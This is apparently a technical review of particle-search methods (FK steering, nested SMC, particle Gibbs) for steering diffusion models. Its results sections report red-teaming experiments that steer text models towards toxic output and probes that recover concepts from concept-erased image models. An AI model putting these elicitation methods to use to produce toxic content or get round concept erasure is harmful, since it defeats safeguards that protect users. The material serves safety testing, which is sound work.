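Copies of a particle start out identical and diverge because the model's later steps are random. How far they diverge depends on how much of the generation is left. MDLM can't revise a token once it has filled it in, so two copies made halfway through will share about half of their text. Some image samplers use no randomness after the initial noise, so copies stay identical to the end unless the tester adds fresh noise when copying.

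The resampling schedule sets how often steps 3 and 4 happen. Singhal and colleagues resampled images after 20, 40, 60 and 80 of 100 steps and again at the end. For MDLM, they resampled every 20 steps in a 1,000-step run. A single step changes a sample very little, so scoring after every step would use a lot of computation and add little new information. Spacing out the resampling also gives copies time to diverge.

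### Why the potentials have to multiply to the final tilt

Let $G_t$ be the potential at step $t$, with time again running backwards from the noise at $T$ to the finished output at 0. The potentials have to satisfy one condition:

$$\prod_{t=T}^{0}G_t=\exp\big(\lambda\,r(x_0)\big).$$

Multiplying a path's probability under the model by all its potentials then gives

$$p(x_T,\dots,x_0)\,\exp\big(\lambda\,r(x_0)\big).$$

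The second factor depends only on the finished output, so summing over all paths that lead to $x_0$ gives $p(x_0)\exp(\lambda r(x_0))$, the unnormalised tilted distribution.

Resampling applies this multiplication one step at a time. A particle with twice the weight of another gets twice as many copies on average, so the population follows the reweighted distribution, apart from chance fluctuations. These fluctuations shrink as $k$ grows, and in the limit the particles match the target distribution exactly. This holds even if the intermediate scores are bad, as long as the weights from each step multiply to the correct total weight.

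The guarantee applies to the whole population of finished particles, with any remaining weights, and not to the single output from step 6. Choosing the highest scorer adds a small best-of-n selection to the search, and with a very large population it would return an extreme output. A tester who wants a typical draw from the tilted distribution can pick a finished particle at random, with probability proportional to its final weight.

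Many sets of potentials satisfy the condition. The simplest choice is $G_t=1$ at every step before the last and $G_0=\exp(\lambda r(x_0))$. The particles then have equal weights until they are finished, so they never interact, and the method is ordinary importance sampling. If it returns the highest-scoring particle, it is best-of-n sampling, which is therefore the special case of particle search with a single weighting at the end.

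### Difference, max and sum potentials

To guide sampling earlier, the potentials must use an intermediate reward $r_t$, which estimates from the unfinished sample how well the final output will score. At the final step, $r_0$ is the true reward. Singhal and colleagues compare three ways to build potentials from these estimates.

The difference potential rewards improvement since the last scoring:

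$$G_t=\exp\big(\lambda(r_t-r_{t+1})\big).$$

In the product, the intermediate estimates each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only $r_0-r_T$. If all particles start fully masked, $r_T$ is the same for each of them.

This potential can fail when a particle reaches a high score early. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the toxicity score, $\lambda=1$, and half of a large population jumps from 1% to 90% while the other half stays at 1%. After resampling, about 99% of the particles are at 90%. In the next round, these particles stay at 90% and get a weight of 1, while the rest rise to 10% and get a weight of 10. The particles at 10% then make up about 10% of the population, which is the correct share. With only eight particles, however, seven might be at 90% while one survives at 1% by chance. If that one rises to 10%, it gets 10/17 of the total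 weight and so about 59% of the next population, even though the other seven still score 90%.

The max potential uses the best estimate so far:

$$G_t=\exp\big(\lambda\max_{s\ge t}r_s\big)\quad\text{for }t\ge1,\qquad G_0=\frac{\exp(\lambda r(x_0))}{\prod_{t\ge1}G_t}.$$

A particle that reached 90% early now keeps its advantage, even if the estimate was a fluke and has since fallen. The potential also counts the same estimate again at every resampling. If two particles stay at 90% and 10% over four rounds, the ratio of their accumulated weights becomes $9^4=6{,}561$ instead of 9. The last potential, $G_0$, divides out the excess, but it can only reweight surviving particles, and in a small population the 10% particle is almost certainly gone by then.

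The sum potential adds up all the estimates so far, $G_t=\exp(\lambda\sum_{s\ge t}r_s)$, with the same kind of correction at the end. It also counts estimates repeatedly, and it gives the most weight to the earliest ones, which are usually the least reliable. With four rounds before the end, the first estimate enters all four potentials and the fourth enters only one. If a trajectory becomes toxic late, resampling will often have dropped it before its score rises.

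In tests on four versions of Stable Diffusion, the max potential did best. With four particles and version 2.1, the average score on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, was 0.616 for max, 0.578 for difference and 0.569 for sum. But all these runs used $\lambda=10$, and max selects more strongly than difference at the same $\lambda$ because of the repeated counting. With a larger $\lambda$, the difference potential might have scored closer to max. For text, Singhal and colleagues used the difference potential throughout.

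### Three ways to score an unfinished sample

The intermediate reward that takes the least compute comes from running the ordinary classifier on the denoised estimate, which is the model's current prediction of the finished output. For text, this prediction is a set of probabilities for each position, so the tester has to turn it into words before running the classifier. With SSD-LM, Singhal and colleagues did this by sampling one text from the predicted probabilities.

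Scoring several completions gives a less noisy estimate. With $N$ completions $x_0^{1},\dots,x_0^{N}$ sampled from the current state, the intermediate reward is

$$r_t=\log\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(r(x_0^{j})\big).$$

If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's score, this is the logarithm of the average score. For MDLM, Singhal and colleagues used 4 completions by default and 16 in an improved version. One run of the diffusion model supplies the probabilities for all masked positions, so the extra completions need no further runs of it, but the classifier must run separately on each completion.

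These completions are also less coherent than the model's real outputs, because the sampler fills all the gaps at once and chooses each token independently of the others. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely in a two-word gap, half of the completions will contain "New Angeles" or "Los York". Early in generation, when nearly everything is a gap, the classifier may be scoring nearly incoherent text.

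Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models with Particle Gibbs Sampling*, reduced the noise differently, by using the most probable completions instead of random ones. The resulting estimate is biased because it misses rare toxic endings, but it varies much less from one scoring to the next. Using only the single most probable completion gave the best results for the computation used.

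The third option is to train a classifier on noisy states, as in the SSD-LM experiments described earlier. Ideally it learns $\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(r(x_0))\mid x_t]$, the quantity that the average over completions approximates. It then needs only one run per scoring, but the tester has to train it first, and for a new reward has to train it again. The training examples are usually real texts or images with noise added, so the estimates are only as good as the match between that data and the model's own outputs. (Ordinary language models, which have no denoised estimate to classify, depend more heavily on learned scores of this kind.)

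Better scoring can matter more than the choice of potential. In one test, Singhal and colleagues steered an image model towards particular ImageNet classes, using four particles and gradient-guided steps. When they scored denoised estimates, the classifier's average probability for the requested class was 0.59 with the difference potential and 0.65 with max. When they used a classifier trained on noisy images, it was 0.88 with either potential. That classifier also supplied the gradients, so better resampling may account for only part of the improvement.

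### A worked example with four particles

For example, the classifier might have rated four unfinished texts 1% toxic at the last resampling point and now rate them 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. If the reward is the log-probability and the potential is the difference potential, each text's weight is the ratio of its new score to its old one, raised to the power $\lambda$.

| Estimated toxicity | Weight, $\lambda=1$ | Expected copies | Weight, $\lambda=10$ | Expected copies |
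|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | about 0 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.29 | 1,024 | about 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.71 | 9.8 million | 0.000004 |
| 20% | 20 | 2.86 | 10.2 trillion | almost exactly 4 |

At $\lambda=1$, the resampling favours the last particle but often keeps others too. All four copies come from the last particle about 26% of the time, and even the 1% particle survives in about 14% of cases. At $\lambda=10$, the chance that any copy comes from a different particle is about 1 in 260,000.

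This is weight degeneracy, in which one particle, or very few, has nearly all of the weight. The work on the other three particles is lost, and the next population contains only continuations of a single partial text. If the classifier's 20% estimate was wrong, no alternatives remain.

The weights at $\lambda=10$ may also be much more extreme than the target distribution requires. Suppose every finished text scores close to 1 or close to 0, and the 20% means that one completion in five is toxic. Raising 1 or 0 to the tenth power doesn't change it. The correct weight of an unfinished text, which is proportional to the average of $s(x_0)^{10}$ over its completions, is then still proportional to its chance of ending up toxic. The four correct weights would be 1, 2, 5 and 20 at any value of $\lambda$. The enormous numbers in the table come from averaging the scores before taking the tenth power,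 the same shortcut that makes gradient guidance fail to sample from the tilted distribution.

FK steering corrects for this by the end if the population is large enough. With four particles, it usually can't, because the ones that deserved more weight are gone. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues avoid the shortcut and apply the exponential before averaging over $K$ completions:

$$\widehat\psi_t=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(\lambda\,r(\hat x_0^{(k)})\big).$$

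This estimate is correct on average if the completions are representative, but it is noisy when toxic completions are rare. If 5% of a particle's completions are toxic, a sample of four contains no toxic completions 81% of the time, and a sample of 16 contains none 44% of the time. A larger $K$ therefore makes the search less likely to drop a promising particle by accident.

### Effective sample size and adaptive resampling

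The effective sample size (ESS) measures how evenly the weight is spread over the particles. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to the number of particles $k$, when all weights are equal. For weights of 1, 2, 5 and 20, it is $28^2/(1+4+25+400)\approx1.8$, so the four particles are equivalent to slightly fewer than two equally weighted ones. At $\lambda=10$, which raises each of these weights to the tenth power, it falls to 1.000002.

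Resampling has a drawback: it drops some particles at random and replaces them with duplicates. This is worthwhile when the weights are very uneven, but not when they are nearly equal. Adaptive resampling therefore computes the ESS at each resampling point and resamples only if it is below a threshold, commonly $k/2$. Otherwise the particles keep their weights, which are then multiplied by the next potential. *SMC with adaptive resampling* notes that a particle's weight can therefore be the product of many potentials.

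In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues give the opposite rule, which skips resampling when the ESS is below $k/2$. The wording is probably a slip, since the appendix cites earlier SMC work for its rule. The standard rule appears in course material on sequential Monte Carlo from Linköping University and in Stone Soup, a software library for tracking moving objects, where the default threshold is half the number of particles. Pani and colleagues follow it too. It is the right rule to use, because the reversed rule would resample only in rounds where the scores hardly differ, which would defeat the purpose of the search. In the example at $\lambda=1$, the ESS of 1.8 is just below the threshold of 2, so the reversed rule would leave the 20% particle with a single copy.

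A search can also resample too little. Pani and colleagues searched for images of the digit 4 with 20 particles. When they used the unmodified model for each step, some wrong digits remained in the final population because the ESS had not dropped far enough to trigger their removal. They also used partial resampling, which keeps more variety by replacing only half of the particles each time.

### Shared ancestry and loss of diversity

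A high ESS doesn't guarantee a varied population. After the resampling at $\lambda=10$, the four particles are identical copies with equal weights, so their ESS is 4. To detect this collapse, a tester has to count the particles' distinct ancestors.

Resampling eliminates ancestors even if the reward has no influence. When all weights are equal, a given particle receives no copies with probability $(1-1/k)^k$, which is 32% for four particles and approaches $1/e$, or 37%, for large populations. Repeated rounds leave fewer and fewer ancestors. In an example from the Linköping University course, all the particles at step 25 descended from a single particle at step 6. Eight equally weighted particles take roughly a dozen rounds on average to reach a single shared ancestor. Selection by reward usually speeds this up, and the MDLM runs had up to 50 rounds.

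The eight finished texts from one such run are therefore likely to share much of their wording. This overlap wastes computation, but it doesn't make texts from different runs alike. It matters less for the published toxicity rates because Singhal and colleagues made 20 separate runs per prompt and kept only the best text from each. A tester who keeps all eight texts from a run should not count them as eight independent findings.

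Diversity also depends on $\lambda$ and the schedule. Singhal and colleagues measured it as the average squared distance between the CLIP representations of the four images from each run. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the difference potential, independent samples had a diversity of 0.32. Particle search reduced this to 0.22 at $\lambda=2$ and 0.11 at $\lambda=10$. Moving the intermediate rounds into the first 30 of the 100 steps raised diversity at $\lambda=10$ to 0.14, since copies then had longer to diverge, but lowered the average GenEval score from 0.53 to 0.48.

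Changing how the copies are drawn can also help. In *FVD*, Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 particles in an image model back to their starting noise. With FK steering at $\lambda=1$, the final particles came from only 5 starting points. Their alternative keeps each particle with a probability equal to its weight divided by the highest weight, and replaces each dropped particle with a variation on a randomly chosen survivor. With this method, the final particles came from 52 starting points.

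The advantage of this scheme is clearest when the weights are similar. If all weights are equal, every particle survives, while ordinary resampling would drop 37% of a large population. The scheme can do worse when the weights are uneven. With weights of 1, 2, 5 and 20, the top particle would be the only survivor 64% of the time, compared with 26% under ordinary resampling. Shekhar and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the number of deaths per round. Systematic resampling, an older remedy and the default in Stone Soup, gives each particle its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. It also keeps every particle when the weights are equal, so it may provide part of the improvement without the new scheme.

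### Gradient guidance as a proposal

All these variants can only select among the texts the model generates. If none of the $k$ particles moves towards a toxic text, resampling has no promising particle to copy. The search can therefore use a different sampler, called the proposal, to advance the particles.

The proposal can use gradient guidance. Each particle's potential is then multiplied by the correction factor from the previous section to give its weight, which cancels the bias that guidance introduces. The twisted diffusion sampler, a 2023 method for image models, is FK steering with guided proposals and the difference potential.

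Pani and colleagues tested the combination on masked models. Approximate gradients alone had corrupted most images of the digit 4, but adding a search with 20 particles produced clean and varied 4s. They had to choose carefully how fast to increase the tilt, because gradients are unreliable early on and a masked model can't repair a wrong pixel later. In their schedule, the tilt reached full strength after about 15 of 100 steps.

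Guided proposals are slow. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Singhal and colleagues report 8.1 seconds for four particles without gradients and 55 seconds with them.

### Choosing among candidates at every step: SVDD

A tester can also improve the proposals without gradients by generating several candidates for each step. Soft value-based decoding in diffusion models (SVDD), which Xiner Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, follows a single trajectory. At each step it samples several next states from the model, chooses one according to the estimated reward, and continues from there. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, SVDD becomes best-of-n at every step.

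SVDD makes it much less likely that a trajectory will miss a good next step by chance. But it keeps only one state at each step, so one misleading estimate can send the whole search in the wrong direction. Running several trajectories side by side doesn't solve this if the search never replaces poor ones with copies of better ones. A trajectory in a poor region then continues to the end, choosing the best of its poor candidates. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues classify SVDD as importance sampling without resampling, in which weights become increasingly uneven over a long generation.

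### Nested SMC and its fully adapted form

Nested SMC combines the choice among candidates with resampling between trajectories. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues adapted it to text diffusion, with $N$ particles and $M$ candidates for each. Let $\psi_t(x_t)=\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda r(x_0))\mid x_t]$ be the average exponentiated reward of the completions of $x_t$. One step works like this:

1. For each particle $x_t$, sample $M$ candidate next states from the model.
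2. Give each candidate the weight $\psi_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\psi_t(x_t)$, the factor by which its prospects improve on those of its parent.
3. Pick one candidate per particle, with chances proportional to these weights.
4. Give the particle the average of its $M$ candidate weights, and use these averages to resample the $N$ particles.

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and a particle at 5% has candidates at 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Their weights are 1, 1, 2 and 4. The search picks the last one half of the time, but the particle's own weight is 2, the average, whichever candidate wins. Using the winner's weight of 4 would count the same stroke of luck twice, once when choosing the candidate and again when resampling the particles. The average is also a steadier guide than the single candidate that ordinary particle search relies on. (Yadala Chanchu and colleagues call the ordinary version, in which the unmodified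 model makes one proposal per particle, bootstrap SMC.)

The ratio in step 2 is their correction to an earlier formulation. In a 2025 tutorial on steering diffusion models, Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues describe an algorithm called "nested SMC" that uses only the numerator, $\psi_{t-1}(x_{t-1})$. Omitting the denominator makes no difference when choosing among one particle's candidates, because they share a parent and the denominator cancels, but it matters when particles compete with one another. With the full ratio, the weights along a trajectory multiply to the final tilt, up to a constant. Without the denominator, every intermediate estimate stays in the product, so the algorithm samples from the wrong distribution however many particles it uses.

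In eight matching settings, the uncorrected version produced toxic text in 3% to 30% of runs, and the corrected one in 29% to 74%. The max potential also counts estimates repeatedly, yet it worked well for images. But those runs had only four intermediate rounds and a correcting potential at the end, while the uncorrected nested version counts the estimates in all 50 rounds and never corrects for it. The uncorrected version probably fills the population with descendants of whichever particle looked best early on.

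In plain nested SMC, each particle picks one candidate before the next resampling, so a particle with good prospects ends up with several copies of the same next state. The fully adapted form generates and scores the candidates first, resamples the parent particles according to their candidates' average scores, and then picks a candidate separately for each copy. Copies of the same parent can therefore continue in different directions immediately, though they will mostly pick the same candidate if it has nearly all the weight.

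Nested methods also need many more classifier calls than bootstrap SMC. Each step scores $M$ candidates per particle with $K$ completions each, so with $N=8$, $M=8$ and $K=16$ the algorithm as written calls the classifier 1,024 times per step, against 128 for bootstrap SMC. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues matched the methods only by the number of diffusion model runs, because a classifier usually takes less compute. This is reasonable for large models but doubtful for MDLM, where the classifiers are about the same size as the model, according to Dang and colleagues.

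### Particle Gibbs

All the methods so far go through the generation once. If every particle acquires an unhelpful opening, a masked model can't go back and change it, and resampling can only choose among what follows. Particle Gibbs sampling, which statisticians introduced in 2010 and Dang and colleagues applied to text diffusion, reruns whole trajectories instead:

1. Generate one complete trajectory with the unmodified model, and store all its intermediate states as the reference.
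2. Start a new population of $k$ particles, one of which replays the reference.
3. At each resampling point, weight all $k$ particles and fill the other $k-1$ places by drawing from the whole population. The reference keeps its own place, whatever its weight.
4. At the end, choose one trajectory as the new reference and return to step 2.

Other particles can copy the reference at any point and continue differently from there, so the next pass can keep the first part of a good text and replace the rest, or drop an opening that turned out badly. At equal computing budgets, two or four passes raised the toxicity rate by about 1 to 3 percentage points over one pass with more particles. The main comparisons with FK steering used a single pass, so the gains over FK steering can't come from rerunning trajectories. A more likely cause is scoring the most probable completion instead of random ones.

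Dang and colleagues state that the method converges to the tilted distribution as the number of passes grows. That result depends on how step 4 chooses the new reference. The standard method draws it at random in proportion to the final weights, so a lower-scoring trajectory sometimes becomes the reference. The algorithm they print always takes the trajectory with the highest weight. Because the old reference is always among the candidates, the reference's reward can never fall from one pass to the next. Over many passes, the search therefore moves towards the highest reward it can reach instead of sampling from the tilted distribution. That suits a tester who wants a single example of a failure, but the random draw is better for learning what the model's toxic outputs are usually like.

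The reported evidence of convergence is that the effective sample size (ESS) of the finished particles rose from 5.6 out of 8 after the first pass to 7.8 after the eighth. The weights became more even, but eight near-copies of a high-scoring reference would also have almost equal weights. Counting how many of the eight texts differ would be a better test.

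## Measured results on toxic text and on images

Singhal and colleagues ran the main experiment on particle search and toxic text, using two small text diffusion models. SSD-LM uses continuous word scores, which also allow gradient guidance. MDLM is a masked model with discrete tokens, and they steered it without gradients.

### The FK steering experiment on toxicity

Each method generated 20 continuations of 50 tokens for each of 15 short openings, and repeated this with three random seeds, for a total of 900 texts. Each run used $\lambda=10$ and resampled 50 times, which meant every 10 steps for SSD-LM (500 steps in total) and every 20 steps for MDLM (1,000 steps in total). Each run returned the finished text with the highest reward. The reward came from an off-the-shelf RoBERTa toxicity classifier, and the holdout classifier was a separate model trained on toxicity datasets in several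 languages.

SSD-LM chose only among the most likely words at each position, those that together held 20% of the probability. This rules out many words that an unrestricted sampler would occasionally use. MDLM had no such limit, but it generated 1,024 tokens each time, and the experiment kept only the first 50. It filled in about one token per step, so on average only one of the 50 kept tokens appeared between resamplings, and the search could react to almost every one.

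For SSD-LM, "better scoring" in the table means using a classifier trained on noisy states. For MDLM, it means sampling 16 completions per particle instead of 4. The perplexities come from GPT-2 XL.

| Model and method | Steering classifier | Holdout classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SSD-LM**, ordinary sample | 0.4% | 1.2% | 23.2 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 21.9 |
| Best-of-8 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 23.0 |
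| Guidance | 22.3% | 22.6% | 40.3 |
| Guidance, learned gradients | 36.5% | 40.3% | 43.3 |
| 4 particles | 8.4% | 14.0% | 22.5 |
| 4 particles, better scoring | 15.2% | 19.6% | 26.3 |
| 8 particles | 25.0% | 29.7% | 23.9 |
| 8 particles, better scoring | 39.0% | 38.0% | 26.9 |
| 4 particles with learned gradients | 55.6% | 56.3% | 36.0 |
| **MDLM**, ordinary sample | 0.3% | 1.9% | 85.3 |
| Best-of-4 | 2.2% | 6.7% | 83.8 |
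| Best-of-8 | 3.7% | 10.8% | 84.6 |
| 4 particles | 23.0% | 29.0% | 81.0 |
| 4 particles, better scoring | 37.0% | 40.2% | 83.0 |
| 8 particles | 53.4% | 48.3% | 74.3 |
| 8 particles, better scoring | 64.7% | 51.7% | 82.9 |

Particle search returned toxic text far more often than best-of-n on both models. With eight trajectories, best-of-n returned toxic text in 3.7% of MDLM runs, and particle search did so in 53.4% or 64.7%. The rate rose less on SSD-LM, from 5.0% to 25.0% or 39.0%. Scoring may explain part of the difference between the models, since even the plain MDLM runs averaged four completions per particle, while the plain SSD-LM runs used one.

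The best MDLM setting raised the toxicity rate about 200-fold according to the steering classifier, but only 27-fold according to the holdout classifier, from 1.9% to 51.7%. The holdout classifier labels more of MDLM's ordinary samples as toxic, and some of those labels may be false positives.

The ratio of the holdout rate to the steering rate also falls as the search gets stronger, from nearly 3 with best-of-8 to 0.8 with eight particles and better scoring. Going from 4 completions to 16 added 11.3 points to the steering rate but 3.4 to the holdout rate, so some of the extra success is probably specific to the classifier that supplied the reward. The published rates don't show how often the classifiers agreed on the same text. In the best MDLM setting, both could have labeled anywhere from 16% to 52% of the texts toxic.

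### How uncertain the base rate is

The 0.3% for ordinary samples is the least certain figure for MDLM. It is based on only about 3 toxic texts in 900 (pooling the seeds), and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07% to 0.97%. The rise to 64.7% could therefore be anywhere from about 66-fold to about 940-fold.

The best-of-8 runs give a better estimate of the base rate. Of 900 runs, 33 returned a toxic text, so at least 33 of the 7,200 draws were toxic, or 0.46%. At that base rate, the best setting's improvement is about 140-fold. The higher base rate also lowers the estimated number of draws best-of-n would need to match that setting from 347 to about 227 per run, which is still 28 times as many trajectories as the particle search used.

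SSD-LM's base rate is just as uncertain. The table's 0.4% is about 4 toxic texts in 900, with an interval from 0.12% to 1.14%. Singhal and colleagues also say that 1% of SSD-LM's samples are toxic, which is closer to the holdout classifier's figure.

These intervals treat the 900 texts as independent, but those texts come from only 15 prompts. This matters most when predicting results for other prompts. For example, if toxicity rates under particle search vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average over 15 prompts has a standard error of 6.5 points, however many texts the tester generates for each. Singhal and colleagues don't report rates for individual prompts.

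### Does particle search beat gradient guidance?

Singhal and colleagues write that FK steering "outperforms both gradient guidance and best-of-n" on toxicity. The 64.7% they cite in the same sentence comes from MDLM, for which they report no guidance results. On SSD-LM, where they tested both FK steering and gradient guidance, whether FK steering did better depended on the number of particles.

The fairest comparison gives guidance and particle resampling the same kind of classifier. With the ordinary classifier, guidance produced toxic text 22.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for four particles and 25.0% for eight. With the classifier trained on noisy states, the figures were 36.5%, 15.2% and 39.0%. In both cases, a single guided trajectory produced toxic text about as often as eight particles and more than twice as often as four.

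The small leads for eight particles are hard to distinguish from chance, because a difference of 2.7 points between two sets of 900 texts has a standard error of about 2 points. The holdout results support particle search more clearly with the ordinary classifier (29.7% against 22.6%), but slightly favour guidance with the classifier trained on noisy states (40.3% against 38.0%). Guidance with learned gradients also clearly beats eight plain particles, though guidance uses the better classifier in that comparison.

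Guidance might have done better or worse at another strength. Singhal and colleagues used one default setting from SSD-LM's developers and did not report results at other strengths. The guided texts had much higher perplexity than those from particle search, so stronger guidance might have produced toxic text more often but made the text even less fluent.

The best result on SSD-LM came from combining four particles with learned gradients, which produced toxic text 55.6% of the time, or 56.3% as measured by the holdout classifier. That is far above either four particles or guidance alone, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from resampling, because there is no baseline that generates four guided texts independently and keeps the most toxic. If every prompt had the same 36.5% chance of yielding a toxic text under guidance, at least one of the four would be toxic 84% of the time,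 which is higher than the combined method's rate. If guidance instead always succeeded on some prompts and never on the others, the figure would stay at 36.5%. The true value lies between these two, so the combination might or might not beat best-of-4 with guidance.

### Equal particle counts and equal compute

Best-of-8 and an eight-particle search run the diffusion model equally often, but best-of-8 calls the classifier only eight times, and particle search calls it far more. An MDLM run with 8 particles and 50 rounds makes 1,600 classifier calls with 4 completions per particle, and 6,400 with 16.

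For MDLM, this probably doesn't matter much. Eight trajectories of 1,000 steps take about 8,000 runs of the diffusion model, each on 1,024 tokens. If the classifier read only the 50 tokens that counted, each call processed about a twentieth as much text as a diffusion run. The classifier is about the same size as MDLM, so 6,400 calls would take roughly as much compute as 300 diffusion runs, or 4% extra. Best-of-n would still have done worse with a few more draws.

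The comparison with guidance is harder to settle because Singhal and colleagues report no running times for text. Guidance needs a backward pass at each step, which typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a guided SSD-LM trajectory took as long as three ordinary ones, guidance would be the more efficient way to find toxic text, but if it took as long as ten, resampling with eight particles would be more efficient.

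### Nested SMC and longer texts

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues tested nested SMC on MDLM with the same two classifiers, but with 50 diffusion steps instead of 1,000 and 150 texts per setting instead of 900. With four particles, the toxicity rate was 25% for bootstrap SMC (ordinary particle search), 39% for nested SMC and 40% for the fully adapted form. With eight particles, the highest rate among the nested methods was 74%.

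The headline comparison with four particles matches only the number of diffusion runs, so it compares 16 classifier calls per step with 128. In the reported settings where the number of classifier calls is equal, the advantage mostly disappears. The table shows the eight-particle results, where $M$ is the number of candidates per particle and $K$ is the number of completions per scoring.

| Method, 8 particles | Classifier calls per step | Steering classifier | Holdout classifier |
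|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap SMC, $K=4$ | 32 | 57% | 48% |
| Bootstrap SMC, $K=16$ | 128 | 67% | 59% |
| Nested SMC, $M=4$, $K=4$ | 128 | 70% | 56% |
| Fully adapted, $M=4$, $K=4$ | 128 | 62% | 55% |
| Nested SMC, $M=8$, $K=16$ | 1,024 | 74% | 59% |
| Fully adapted, $M=8$, $K=16$ | 1,024 | 74% | 59% |

With 128 calls per step, the three methods perform about equally well, given a standard error of around 4 points for each rate. Another table in the paper gives 59% instead of 70% for nested SMC in the same setting, which suggests how much the results vary. Raising the number of calls to 1,024 lifts the steering rate to 74% but leaves the holdout rate at 59%, the same as for bootstrap SMC with 128 calls. For short texts, then, a tester could get most of the benefit by scoring each particle more carefully, without nesting.

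Adding particles helped more than either. With $K=16$, going from four particles to eight raised the rate for bootstrap SMC from 31% to 67%.

The case for the fully adapted form is stronger for long texts. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues varied the length of the passage that the classifier scored, using eight particles, $M=8$ and $K=4$:

| Scored tokens | Bootstrap SMC | Nested SMC | Fully adapted |
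|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 70% | 68% |
| 100 | 40% | 50% | 51% |
| 300 | 29% | 30% | 47% |

The classifier gives the whole passage a single score, so one toxic sentence among 300 tokens may not change it much, even though a longer text has more room for an insult. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues add that early guesses about a long text are less reliable, so the search has less useful information when it decides which particles to copy. At 300 tokens, the fully adapted form leads nested SMC by 17 points, about three standard errors, with the same number of classifier calls. This is the paper's best evidence that a more elaborate particle method finds more toxic text, though it comes from a single setting.

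The perplexities in the main results table of the nested SMC paper don't show that the toxic texts were fluent, because they appear to come from separate runs steered for fluency. The table lists 85.3 for ordinary MDLM samples, 55.5 for best-of-n and 49.0 for bootstrap SMC, next to the toxicity rates. Singhal and colleagues report the same three values for ordinary MDLM samples and for runs that used GPT-2's perplexity as the reward. When they steered MDLM towards toxicity with four particles, the perplexity was 81.0.

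### Images: preference scores and object classes

For images, Singhal and colleagues used benign rewards, mainly the preference model ImageReward. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPS, a second preference model, and GenEval, the prompt-matching benchmark, did not supply the reward, so they serve much the same purpose as a holdout classifier.

| Method | ImageReward | HPS | GenEval | Seconds |
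|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary image | 0.187 | 0.245 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.737 | 0.265 | 0.52 | 7.3 |
| Guidance | 0.668 | 0.245 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 4 particles | 0.898 | 0.263 | 0.55 | 8.1 |
| 4 particles with guidance | 1.290 | 0.268 | 0.56 | 55 |

(The 7.3 seconds is the time to generate four independent images.)

On images, four particles beat guidance in less than half the time, the opposite of the result on SSD-LM. Guidance raised ImageReward considerably but left HPS and GenEval almost unchanged, which suggests that it mostly exploited quirks of the reward model. Particle search improved all three. Adding guidance to the particles produced the highest ImageReward score but improved the other two measures only slightly, and it took 55 seconds, nearly seven times as long as the particles alone. A tester could run about 27 particles without gradients in that time, but the table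 doesn't include that result.

Best-of-n also did much better against particle search on images than on toxic text. Best-of-4 achieved 77% of particle search's ImageReward gain and a slightly higher HPS score. This is probably because images people like aren't rare. A set of four usually contains a fairly good one, while a set of eight MDLM texts almost never contains a toxic one. The advantage of particle search over best-of-n seems to depend heavily on how rare the target is.

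The ImageNet test described earlier had a rarer target than toxic text from MDLM, since each of the 1,000 classes would appear in 0.1% of ordinary images if the model produced them all equally often. With a classifier trained on noisy images, the best of the four particles reached a probability of 0.94 for the requested class with the difference potential and 0.96 with max. With the ordinary classifier, the corresponding probabilities were 0.72 and 0.70.

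These are high probabilities for such rare targets, but every run in this test used gradient guidance as well as resampling. Without results for guidance alone or best-of-n, the test can't show how much the particles contributed.

### Unsafe images and models with erased concepts

There appears to be no published test of particle resampling on unsafe images, or on image models whose developers have tried to remove a concept. Most red-teaming of image models has searched over prompts instead. In *FLIRT* (2023), for example, a language model writes new prompts based on a few handwritten ones, and two image classifiers check whether the resulting images are unsafe.

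*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work on trajectories. It studies concept erasure, which changes a model's weights so that it no longer draws a given thing, and tests seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erased concepts were harmless ones, consisting of ten objects, including a church and a golf ball, and three art styles. One of the paper's probes adds extra noise after each denoising step, repeats the generation several times, and keeps the image that best matches the concept's name according to CLIP. This is best-of-n with a more random sampler. It does not score unfinished images or copy promising ones.

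The noise probe recovered some concepts that had seemed erased. For the erasure method ESD-u, a separate classifier recognised the concept in 1.0% of images from the standard prompt and in 27.7% of those from the probe. For ESD-x the rate rose from 3.6% to 30.7%, but for the most robust method, STEREO, it rose only from 0.0% to 1.1%. Searching for an input that triggers the concept usually worked better, with rates of 66% for ESD-x and 32% for ESD-u. However, the noise probe did better on two of the seven methods, and it recovered the church concept in cases where both kinds of input search had failed.

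Extra noise accounted for only part of the increase. The standard sampler for these models is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, and it almost never produced the erased concepts. For three of the erasure methods, Lu and colleagues also tried samplers with a normal amount of randomness, which produced the concepts at rates of 13% to 21%. Extra noise raised the rates to between 22% and 31%. These higher rates don't measure how likely the model is to produce an erased concept when people run it normally, because the probe changes how the model samples.

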